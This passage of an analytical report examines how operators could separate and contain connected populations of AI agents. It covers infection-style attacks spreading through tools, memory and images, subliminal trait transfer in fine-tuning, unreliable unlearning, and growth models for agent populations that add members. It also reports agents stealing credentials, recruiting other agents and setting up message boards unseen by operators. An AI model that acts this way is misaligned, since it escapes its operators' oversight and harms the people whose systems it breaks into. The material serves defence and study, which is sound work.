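With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools, and from 38.3% to 6.1% for attacks through memory. It was less effective against misleading prompts on common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. INFA-Guard had the lowest share, or tied for it, in nine of ten comparisons. In groups of 50 agents, 9.2% misbehaved after three rounds with INFA-Guard, compared with 17.3% without a defense.

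This is good evidence that an operator can repair a group without shutting it down. But INFA-Guard needs labelled examples for training and must observe at least one round of discussion before it can act. Its results measure how agents behave over three rounds, and an agent could behave well while still storing a harmful memory. The operator must also be able to replace any agent in the group and edit its messages. In a mixed ecosystem, nobody can do this to every agent.

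### Information that has crossed a boundary

An agent may also learn something true that it should not know. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a financial institution that uses an information barrier to keep its advisory side's confidential knowledge of pending deals from its trading side.

In the example, an advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. If the trading agent's reply contains information related to the deal, the advisory agent holds it alongside the restricted data, and the two agents have together breached the barrier. Neither has broken a rule on its own, since the advisory agent was allowed to read the data and the trading agent was allowed to answer.

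The request could also leak information in the other direction. If the advisory agent asked for the recent trading history of one company's shares, the trading agent might infer that a deal was coming, even if the request didn't mention one.

The institution can detect either leak only by looking at both agents' records together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes a shared ledger that records when an agent reads data from one side of a barrier. A separate program checks the ledger before each action and blocks any that involves the other side. In the example, the program would stop the advisory agent's request before it reached the trading agent.

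If the program only reads logs afterwards, it can detect the breach but cannot prevent it. An organisation that uses another company's agents may have only this option, because the company may let it see logs but not block actions. The proposal covers one organisation and leaves open how two would share a ledger. It is also a conceptual design without experimental evidence, and Kaptein and Khan, who co-wrote it, are affiliated with a company developing such a system.

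The right remedy depends on the information. If an agent has disclosed a password, its operator can change the password, which makes every copy of the old one useless. Hugging Face did this with at least some of the credentials that OpenAI's agents stole, and it didn't need OpenAI's help.

To remove knowledge of a planned merger from both agents, the institution can end their sessions, delete the records and start fresh copies, whereas human staff cannot forget a deal on request. Restarting the agents works only if neither has passed the information on or acted on it. If the trading agent has already bought shares, restarting it does not reverse the purchase.

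If the trading agent belongs to another firm, the institution may have no way to check that the firm has deleted what it received. The institution might have to rely on a contract, or wait until the merger is public and the information has lost its value.

### Traits and data in model weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of data. The firm in the codebase example might fine-tune its model on the records of a year of joint work to make it better at maintaining the code. The obvious risk is that the model learns secrets from the records. It might also acquire traits from the other firm's agents, even if nobody can see those traits in the records.

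Cloud and co-authors demonstrated this second possibility in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue lists of numbers. The researcher discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the rest. The student can then become more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

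This happens reliably only if the teacher and the student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to produce the same numbers learns much the same shift, and with it a preference for cats. Models built from a different base represent concepts differently, so the same numbers don't teach them the same shift. Blank and colleagues removed more than half of the acquired behaviour by resetting the student's activity along the learned direction.

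Two firms whose agents run on the same commercial model therefore have reason to be careful with joint records, because removing harmful text from the records may not remove every trait. If the firms use different base models, subliminal learning is much less of a worry, though a model can still learn whatever the records openly contain.

The effect is fragile even with a shared base model. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given before each question. In one test, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. One student did so in 50.4% with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with none.

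Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new tasks and treats this as evidence of a general phenomenon. But that work also used low-rank training (LoRA) and a shared base model, so it doesn't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. Cloud and co-authors had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but they used a fine-tuning service whose training method is not public, so it is hard to say how often ordinary commercial training would produce it.

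A hidden trait is hard to test for because the tester has to guess what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares 30 favourite colours and finds that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A developer that tests only for the teacher's favourite colour could miss a change in the student's preference for a similar one.

Prevention looks more promising than detection. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty during fine-tuning, so that training minimises

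L(t) = L_task + λ(t) × D

where L_task is the error on the training data, D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the base model, and λ(t) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is at full strength for the first third of training and then falls steadily to zero.

Ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when the penalty was added. On written-out solutions to maths problems, the increase was 3.32 points without the penalty and 0.85 with it. The students trained with the penalty still learned most of the maths: their accuracy rose by an average of 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Rewording the data often failed to prevent the transfer. Penalties concentrated late in training worked less well, so a developer does better to apply the penalty from the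 start, but it will do so only if it suspects a problem before training.

If the training has already happened, the developer can try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model while keeping its other abilities. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining without the data as the gold standard, but too expensive for modern language models. Most methods therefore adjust the existing model, for example by training it to do worse on the material it should forget.

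The latest evidence on these unlearning methods is discouraging. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge, in some cases by training the model on related data. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the material when somebody rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. Unlearning may still make information harder to extract, but an operator should not assume it has removed a secret.

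*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that unlearning also requires the developer to identify what the model should forget and represent it as data. This is possible for a known password but much harder for a trait acquired through subliminal learning, because no single record contains the trait and the developer might have to treat the whole dataset as suspect.

A developer can avoid the problem by restoring a saved copy of the model. With LoRA, the fine-tuned weights are the original weights plus a separate addition, so a developer that has kept the two apart can discard the addition and get the original model back exactly. So researchers have found subliminal learning in the same conditions that make it easiest to undo. Discarding the addition also removes the useful part of the fine-tuning, and if the developer has since trained all the weights further, it needs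 an older copy of the whole model.

### How far starting again solves the problem

An operator willing to discard enough can therefore remove almost all the residue on its own machines by ending the sessions, wiping the memories and going back to an earlier version of the model. This is a strong reply to the claim that residue makes separation difficult. It limits R(t) in the earlier formula, the burden of removing residue from an operator's own systems, to little more than the loss of everything its agents have built or learned since contact began.

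After a week of contact, there may be very little to remove, but after a year it could be a large part of the firm's work. The maximum burden of removal therefore rises with time, and the actual burden probably does too, because models write new memories from old ones and sources get lost in summaries. But none of these studies measured how the burden changes as contact continues.

Starting again also requires a copy from before the contact, and the operator may not know when the contact began. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to notice the message board in its package store. An operator that took as long but kept only a week of backups might have had no clean copy left.

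The larger limit is that an operator can restart only its own agents. A restarted agent can pick up an old plan from a shared document, and another firm can keep its agents' memories of the contact indefinitely. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rollback becomes much harder once agents share memory and are linked in a network. Whether another operator has to cooperate depends on what remains and who holds it.

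| Residue | Remedy | Must another operator cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved records and memories | Trace and delete derived copies, or wipe the store | Only for copies that it holds or controls |
| Adopted plan | End the session and remove the plan from files and memories | Only if its agents have adopted the plan or it controls a file containing it |
| Disclosed password | Change the password | No, if the owner can change it alone |
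| Other disclosed information | Restart the agents and delete their records, or wait until the information loses its value | Yes, if the information has reached its agents |
| Data or traits in model weights | Restore an earlier version or retrain; unlearning is unreliable | Only if it trained its own model on the data or controls the affected weights |

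## How population size and links affect whether separation works

Closing channels and removing residue is worthwhile only if the separated groups do less harm than they did together. After separation, a harmful behaviour might die out in both groups or continue unchanged in each. Two kinds of mathematical model help predict which will happen. In a contagion model, the number of agents stays the same and a behaviour passes between them. In a growth model, the agents add new members to their group, and larger groups may be better at adding them.

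### Contagion when agents meet at random

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) models an attack on agents that can read images. An attacker puts a doctored image into one agent's album. The agent keeps retrieving the image, which makes the agent behave maliciously. In each round, all the agents pair off at random. One agent in each pair asks a question about an image, and the other answers and keeps a copy of the image.

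Let *x* be the share of agents that are infected, *a* the chance that a healthy agent picks up the behaviour from an infected one, and *r* the chance that an infected agent recovers during a round. Then

x(next round) = x + ½ a x(1 − x) − r x

The factor of one half is there because only the answering agent receives the image. While *x* is small, the infection spreads if *a* is more than twice *r*. With *a* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the infected share grows by about 20% a round at first and levels off at two-thirds.

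This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents. If an operator splits the population in half, each agent still has one conversation a round, so the infection spreads as easily as before in any half that contains it. Splitting helps only if one half has no infected agents. Ma and colleagues ran most of their experiments with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. Splitting those 128 at random straight away would have had only about a 12% chance of leaving one half uninfected. Without a defence, the infection reached about half of the agents by the eighth round and nearly all by the sixteenth, so the operator would have to act very early or know which agents were infected.

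Changing *a* or *r* works better in this model. In the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, each agent simulates its own future conversations, checks whether they have become repetitive, and deletes suspect images. This kept the share of agents ever infected to 5.47% or less. They tested the defence mainly on attacks through images, and attacks through text may spread differently. Their equation describes the average for a large population in which any agent can meet any other, so it poorly describes agents that work in fixed teams.

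### Contagion on a network

For agents with fixed links, the standard result comes from the study of disease. It starts from the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent and a 1 wherever two agents are linked. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, measures how well the network sustains spread. If every agent has *d* links, λ equals *d*. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, showed that for a wide range of diseases the shape of the network matters only through λ. In the simplest models, an infection dies out if

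λ × a/r < 1

where *a* is now the chance of passing the behaviour along one link in one time step.

In a fully connected group of *n* agents, each agent has *n* − 1 links, so λ is *n* − 1. With 100 agents and an *a*/*r* of 0.015, λ × *a*/*r* is about 1.5, and the behaviour can persist. If the operator splits the group into two fully connected halves, λ falls from 99 to 49 in each half, and the product falls to about 0.7. The behaviour then dies out in both halves, even if both contained infected agents.

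Halving the group does not stop a more contagious behaviour. If *a*/*r* is 0.05, halving reduces the product from about 5 to about 2.5, and the operator would need five groups of 20 to bring it below 1. Splitting a fully connected group in half stops the behaviour only if the product was between 1 and about 2 beforehand.

So the two contagion models disagree about splitting, and the reason is what they assume about contact. In the random-pairs model an agent has one conversation a round however many others there are, whereas in the network model an agent with twice as many links has twice as much contact. Real teams seem to fall in between. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) counts messages between coding agents and finds an average of 6.1 per run in teams of two and 71.3 in teams of eight. That is about three messages per agent in the small teams and nine in the large ones, although the number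 of teammates rose from one to seven. Splitting such a team would reduce each agent's exposure, but by less than the network model predicts. (These are counts of ordinary messages, so they don't show how often a behaviour would pass along with them.)

### Leaving some links open

Operators will often miss a channel between groups or want to keep one. *Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2013) gives the condition for two groups that are still partly joined. The λ of the joined network is never lower than that of the better-connected group alone, so incomplete separation can't do better than complete separation, though it can do nearly as well.

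Suppose an operator splits the same 100 agents, with *a*/*r* at 0.015, into two groups of 50. If each agent keeps one link to a counterpart in the other group, λ rises only from 49 to 50. If the operator fails to cut a random share *s* of all the links between the groups, λ is roughly 49 + 50*s*, and the behaviour still dies out as long as *s* is below about 35%.

Separation may help against behaviours that need repeated contact to survive, but it does not help with a stolen password or with a behaviour contagious enough to persist within a single group.

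Which links stay open also matters. Wang and colleagues found that λ tends to be higher when the remaining links join agents that are central in their own groups. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that highly connected hubs make an infection easier to sustain. For instance, a coordinator linked to 99 agents that have no other links gives a λ of about 10, and removing the coordinator reduces λ to zero. But Prakash and colleagues point out that an agent with few links can matter too if it bridges groups that have little other contact.

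An operator could therefore look for the smallest set of links or members whose removal brings λ below a target. Saha, Adiga and colleagues developed methods for this in *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius To Control Epidemic Spread* (2015). Their main algorithm looks for links that lie on many closed walks, which are routes through the network that return to their starting point. It doesn't always find the smallest set, but they prove a limit on how much larger its choice can be.

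These methods need a map of the links, which OpenAI didn't have when its agents set up their message boards. The condition on λ also assumes that contact works both ways, but an agent may be able to read a page it cannot edit. Wang and colleagues note that the true threshold may be higher than the formula gives, so a behaviour slightly above the calculated threshold might still die out.

### A population that adds its own members

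Crawley and Tanaka ask when a population of misbehaving agents can increase its own numbers. Agents might use stolen credentials to start new agents, or recruit agents that are already running, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. The equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κ p(N) − μ]

and the chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of agents in the population |
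| dN/dt | Rate at which that number changes over time |
| τ | Average length of one attempt to add agents |
| p(N) | Chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds |
| κ | Average number of agents added per existing agent when an attempt succeeds |
| μ | Expected share of existing agents lost during one attempt, for example because somebody shuts them down |
| N_ref | A reference population size, such as the largest group tested |
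| p_ref | Chance of success at that size |
| β | Collaboration gain, or how fast the chance of failure falls as the population grows |

The population grows when κp(N) is greater than μ, that is, when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If κ is no bigger than μ, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

The formula for p(N) comes from treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the remaining cases but multiplies the work. If agents divide the search and share what they find, a group twice as large can do twice the work in the same time, so each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

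Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds a 10% chance of success. The population needs a 20% chance to replace its losses, and β is 0.035, so doubling the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, N_crit is about 463, which means that a population of 16 would shrink but one of 500 agents of the same kind would grow.

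Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The effect depends on cooperation. If each agent makes its own attempts and succeeds with a fixed chance *q*, the population grows when *q* is above μ/κ, whatever its size. Splitting that population would achieve nothing, because its agents don't cooperate.

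### Splitting 900 agents

Crawley and Tanaka do not apply their example to separation, but their formula makes this easy. Suppose somebody splits 900 connected agents into two groups of 450 that can no longer exchange anything.

| Case | p_crit | β | N_crit | 900 connected agents | Two groups of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka's example | 0.20 | 0.035 | about 463 | Grow | Both shrink |
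| Faster removal | 0.22 | 0.035 | about 954 | Shrink | Both shrink |
| Stronger collaboration | 0.20 | 0.07 | about 86 | Grow | Both grow |

With the original numbers, separation works. Removing agents 10% faster also works, without splitting the population or losing any useful work the agents were doing together. If collaboration is stronger, two groups are not enough, and the operator would need at least 11.

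The split in the original case also succeeds only narrowly. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. The 900 connected agents then gain about 17 members per attempt on average, and each group of 450 loses about one member every three attempts. If the operator waits for two more attempts before splitting, the average population rises to about 934, and half of that is above the threshold. (Both attempts fail about three-fifths of the time, which leaves the population smaller, but a single success would take it far past 934.) Splitting the original 900 into groups of 500 and 400 would also fail, because the larger group would grow.

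A lucky success could also undo the effect of the split, so splitting makes takeoff less likely but doesn't rule it out. The equation describes averages, and a group of 450 still has about a 20% chance of success at each attempt. One success would take it back above 463 unless κ were below about 0.04.

Missed channels can also matter much more in the growth model than in the contagion example. If each group of 450 could use 3% of the other's work, it would perform like a group of about 463 and stop shrinking. With four groups of 225, each could use up to about 35% of each other group's work and still shrink. An operator who expects to miss some channels should therefore make the groups much smaller than N_crit.

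Ecologists have studied incomplete separation as movement between two habitats. *Expansion or extinction* (2010) models two populations that behave almost independently when they exchange few members, so one can stay large while the other stays small. Above a critical rate of movement, both expand or both die out. When the model includes random births and deaths, the difference in size eventually ends even with little movement. Moving members between populations is different from sharing discoveries, but the result again suggests that a nearly complete separation may hold for a while and then fail.

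### How group capability scales

All of these numbers depend on how much a group gains from extra members. Crawley and Tanaka assume that useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents. If work instead rises more slowly, as N^0.72, the threshold in their example moves from 463 to about 1,714, and the population of 900 agents shrinks without any intervention. If a bottleneck makes work level off as the population grows, the threshold in their illustration is about 550.

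In a third version, congestion makes very large groups less productive, and a population grows only if it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Splitting can then backfire, since a connected population of 3,000 would shrink but two separate groups of 1,500 would both grow. But congestion only matters if the surplus agents get in the way. If they can stand idle or organise into smaller teams, the levelling-off version is more realistic.

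The largest measured groups come from Microsoft Research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild five large programs from scratch without internet access. The agents had no central coordinator, so they chose their own tasks, messaged one another and kept shared notes. The average share of tests passed was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. For one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

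Treating these scores as chances of success gives a β of about 0.026 for the five programs together and 0.056 for pandoc, so the 0.035 in Crawley and Tanaka's example is at least plausible. But rebuilding software is a different task from acquiring new agents, and each extra agent also added computation, so cooperation did not produce all of the gain.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computation. They trained a model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. With eight hires, its score on a difficult test of mathematical proof rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Across their benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the average gain. Eight independent agents, with a selector choosing among their answers,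 scored about as well as the organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent agents.

Agents may not need to talk much to benefit from being numerous. When one agent's success is useful to all of them, as a stolen credential would be, blocking discussion might change little if they can still share results. Anthropic's search for software flaws is consistent with this, since connected and independent agents found similar numbers of flaws per token where they searched the same directories.

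Adding agents doesn't always improve performance. The organisation brought no gains on coding benchmarks, and the same set-up lowered the scores of two other models, each on 12 of 16 benchmarks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and found that performance falls when the coordination doesn't suit the task. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported that performance follows an S-shaped curve as agents are added, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites later work in which the gains level off or reverse.

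There is much less evidence on hacking, which is closer to what the growth model describes. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical population falls from about 1,780 at the lowest β to about 88 at the highest. The 900 agents would therefore need no splitting at the lowest β, but far more than two groups at the highest.

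Each of those fits also uses only three data points. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

### Scarce resources and visible groups

The growth model also assumes that κ stays constant, which means computers, credentials and recruitable agents never run short. If shortages had cut κ by a tenth by the time the population reached 900, p_crit would be about 0.22 and the population would shrink.

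Agents can exhaust a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a simulation in which 5 to 100 agents draw on a pool of fixed capacity. With standard methods, groups survived for less time as agents were added, and they had nearly collapsed by 50 agents. The paper's own method, which divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents present, did much better. So the groups failed partly because their members took too much, and better coordination could let a larger population survive on the same resources.

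A shortage of resources may also do little to limit a population that can move on to new targets. I would not count on it to contain agents that can break into other people's computers, at least until they run out of computers that are easy to break into.

The last assumption is that each agent's risk of being lost doesn't depend on the size of its group. Large groups may be easier to notice, as with the OpenAI agents whose traffic made a package store unavailable. Higher losses in large groups would help contain them but would make separation less effective. If splitting 900 agents makes them less conspicuous and lowers p_crit from 0.20 to 0.19, the threshold falls to about 325, and both groups of 450 grow. An operator that separates agents should therefore keep watching each group at least as closely as before.

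### Increasing a population in tested steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing" because a small group of agents can seem safe in tests when a larger one would not be. A laboratory would run gradually larger groups in a controlled environment and measure how the agents' success at hacking or copying themselves changes. It would then estimate the threshold, N_crit, and keep deployments below it. The laboratory would repeat this for each new generation of models, since more capable agents or better collaboration would lower the threshold.

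Deployments are currently much larger than tests. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while the largest group in the published results that Crawley and Tanaka found for OpenAI's agents on security tasks had 16 agents. The tasks differ, but the comparison is a reasonable argument for testing larger groups.

Pacing could take many attempts, partly because the effect of group size is small compared with the noise. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, going from 16 to 32 agents raises the chance of success from 10% to about 12%. A laboratory would need roughly 1,700 attempts at each size for that difference to be twice its standard error. Going from 16 to 128 agents raises the chance to about 16%, and meeting the same standard would take only about 230 attempts at each size. Larger steps are much more informative, but they carry more risk of passing the threshold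 during a test, so the environment has to be secure enough to hold a population that is trying to grow.

A laboratory also controls only its own agents. Two laboratories might each establish that a population of 450 agents is safely below the threshold and deploy that many. If the groups found a shared channel and cooperated, they would form a population of 900 that neither laboratory had tested.

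## Why a connected arrangement becomes costly to undo

Two populations of agents may stay connected even when they are technically easy to separate, because the firms that run them would lose too much by leaving. This loss is S(t) in the earlier formula, the cost of replacing lost services. Economists' research on similar losses in railways, keyboards and video recorders helps explain why such losses can grow, and offers a test of when they justify intervention.

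### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that early events influence which arrangement prevails later, even when others were once possible. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard, his main example, survived because typists had learned it and offices bought the machines that typists knew.

According to the economic history entry *Path Dependence*, David's early articles listed three conditions under which an arrangement becomes costly to undo. The parts of a system have to fit together, users gain when more of them share a technique, and their investments are hard to reverse. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, meets all three. Railways that share a gauge can run trains over one another's track, so new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured a different one. Existing railways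 were reluctant to change gauge unless their neighbours did too.

Lock-in occurs when the leading arrangement has become so attractive that new users choose it whatever their own preferences. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model shows how this can happen by chance. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. If early adopters happen to put one technology far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer its rival choose the leader. The rival might have served people better in the long run.

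Connections between agents bring increasing returns, or benefits that grow with use, for several reasons. A purchasing agent is more useful if it can deal with a thousand suppliers' agents than with ten. A common protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages, lets a firm reach all of them in the same way. Without one, connecting each of 1,000 firms to all the others might take 499,500 separately designed links.

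Even if no new firm joins, agents that work together for years accumulate order histories and saved memories, and staff reorganise their work around the agents. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting capital equipment. A firm that no longer employs anyone who can order parts by phone would have to rebuild that ability before disconnecting its purchasing agents.

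David also emphasises expectations. People can coordinate without central direction if experience has given them compatible ideas of what others will do. A firm that expects its suppliers to connect their agents next year may therefore connect its own now, even though few partners are connected yet.

### An example with 1,000 firms

Suppose that an isolated deployment of agents is worth 10 more to a firm than a connected one with no partners, perhaps because it needs fewer security checks. Each firm in the connected group, counting the firm itself, adds 0.1 to the value of being connected. With *n* connected firms, the private gain from being one of them is

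G(n) = 0.1n − 10

A firm's gain from being connected rather than isolated is zero at 100 firms, negative below that number and positive above it. At 1,000 firms the gain is 90, so a firm that leaves on its own loses 90.

The first 100 firms need some other reason to connect, such as a subsidy, a large customer that insists on it, or a belief that others will follow. If that reason never appears, the same 1,000 firms may all stay isolated.

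Now suppose that each connected firm also causes 95 of harm, spread evenly across all 1,000 firms, connected or not, for instance by making a shared market less stable. The totals below compare each firm's position with what it would be if no firm connected.

| Connected firms | Private gain from connecting | Harm to every firm | Total for a connected firm | Total for an isolated firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
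| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 50 | −5 | 4.75 | −9.75 | −4.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| 500 | 40 | 47.5 | −7.5 | −47.5 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 95 | −5 | – |

When all 1,000 firms are connected, each is 5 worse off than if all were isolated. But a firm that disconnects on its own loses 90 and reduces its own share of the harm by only about 0.1, so no firm leaves.

Firms are trapped because the harm still reaches them after they disconnect. If it fell only on connected firms, any firm could escape it by leaving and would gain 5.

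The firms could escape by leaving together. Once fewer than 100 remain connected, the rest prefer to leave too, so 901 of the 1,000 would have to leave first. When the group had 150 members, 51 would have been enough. Each firm that joins therefore adds one to the number that must agree to leave. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that one party acting alone can disrupt a convention but cannot establish a new one.

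A charge on connected firms would remove the need for an agreement, because each firm would then want to leave on its own. The charge would have to exceed 5 with 150 connected firms and 90 with 1,000.

Separating only some of the firms could make matters worse. If half of them left, the average firm would be 27.5 worse off than if no firms were connected, compared with 5 if nobody left. The harm would fall by half, but the private gains would fall by more than three-quarters, because the remaining firms would also have fewer partners.

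### When persistence is a mistake

A connection can be hard to leave, as in the example, without being a bad one. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* that an arrangement can persist without being inefficient, and that even one people regret may be too expensive to change. On their view, path dependence is a reason to intervene only if there is a remediable error, one that somebody could correct for less than the correction is worth. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

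First-degree path dependence means that an early choice persists but causes no inefficiency. In the example without the harm, early events helped decide that the firms would be connected, and each firm stays connected because the others are. The firms have no reason to regret this, since each is 90 better off than if all were isolated.

In the second degree, people choose without good information and later regret a choice that is costly to reverse. Suppose the harm becomes apparent only after all 1,000 firms have connected, and that going back would cost each firm 20 in new staff and systems. Leaving together would bring each firm a benefit of only 5, so it is better for them to stay. They made a costly choice, but they could not have known better at the time. (This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before people know what is wrong with it.)

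Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. If going back would bring each firm a benefit of 5 at a cost of only 2, and the firms know about the harm, all of them would gain 3 by leaving together. The Mises Institute describes this strong form as one in which all users prefer the alternative, but the established technology survives because they cannot coordinate. If negotiating and enforcing an agreement cost another 4 per firm, going back would cost each firm 6 to gain 5, so it would not be worthwhile.

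So the objection does not defeat the argument about delay, but anyone making that argument has to show how the cost of going back will change over time. If going back costs 2 per firm today and will cost 6 in two years, firms that wait lose the chance to correct the error profitably. If going back gets cheaper, an error that is too expensive to fix now could become worth fixing later.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) doubt that such errors are common. They write that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets and rest on fairly narrow assumptions. One reason to expect few such errors is that somebody could profit by correcting them. In the example, a company that organised the departure of all 1,000 firms at a cost of 2 each could share a net gain of 3,000 with them. Economists still dispute the historical cases, including the keyboard.

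That reply is harder to apply to connected agents. In a mixed ecosystem no company owns the whole network, so a company that organised a departure from it might struggle to charge everyone who benefited. The arrangement may also harm people who have no part in it and cannot bargain with the firms. Margolis and Liebowitz acknowledge that less is known outside markets.

Harm to outsiders can justify a charge or a rule even if nobody is locked in. Lock-in affects how large the charge has to be and how much the firms lose if a rule forces them to separate.

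### How far firms are committed already

The protocols for connecting agents are recent. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way for AI systems to use tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents find one another and hand over tasks. Both companies have since moved their protocols to projects under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software.

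Tomašev and colleagues cite such protocols in their forecast of a permeable agent economy, but a protocol's popularity is a poor measure of how much firms rely on outside agents. A firm that uses MCP only to let its own agents read its own database has no outside partner to lose. Even a firm that uses A2A to order through a supplier's agent may be able to place the same order on a website.

There is little direct evidence of reliance. Planned connections were rare among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, which suggests that many firms are still below the threshold in the example, though those companies were not a representative sample. A firm could test its own reliance by switching off its agents' outside connections for a day and recording which work stopped, but this would miss losses that take longer to appear.

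The design of the protocols may matter before reliance is high. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, expect early choices about identity, responsibility and security to "compound over time". Their paper draws on interviews, workshops and private discussions with practitioners in 2024 and 2025. They do not measure how fast the choices compound, but a mechanism is plausible.

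Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a protocol that has no reliable way to identify an agent's operator, and somebody later adds one. The first firm to upgrade gains little, because it cannot yet identify anyone else. If it refuses messages from agents without identification, it loses most of its partners. Moving the protocol to an independent foundation makes it harder for one company to change the rules for its own benefit, but doesn't remove this problem.

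### Conventions in groups of agents

Agents might also become attached to shared ways of working that no firm planned. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each round, paired agents running on the same model each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group.

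Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models, and groups of up to 200 also settled on one. A version with two letters shows the mechanism. Agents running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so a letter that gained a small lead produced more matches and spread further.

The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In one case the group abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

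These thresholds differ greatly from the 901 firms in the example. An agent that maximised its expected points would switch only once more than half of its partners had. A threshold of 2% must therefore come from how the model reacts to a few recent encounters. Firms that compare the value of staying with the value of leaving would probably switch less readily.

The effort needed to establish a convention may also be a poor guide to the effort needed to reverse it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) combined experiments with a mathematical model of large groups. For a DeepSeek model and one pair of words, a committed group of 3% could switch the population from one word to the other, but switching it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. They also found that a population could sometimes reach a convention it could not otherwise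 reach by adopting an intermediate one first, though such routes were uncommon. Somebody trying to undo a harmful convention might therefore do better to aim for an intermediate one first than to try to restore the old one directly, provided the group doesn't get stuck at the intermediate one.

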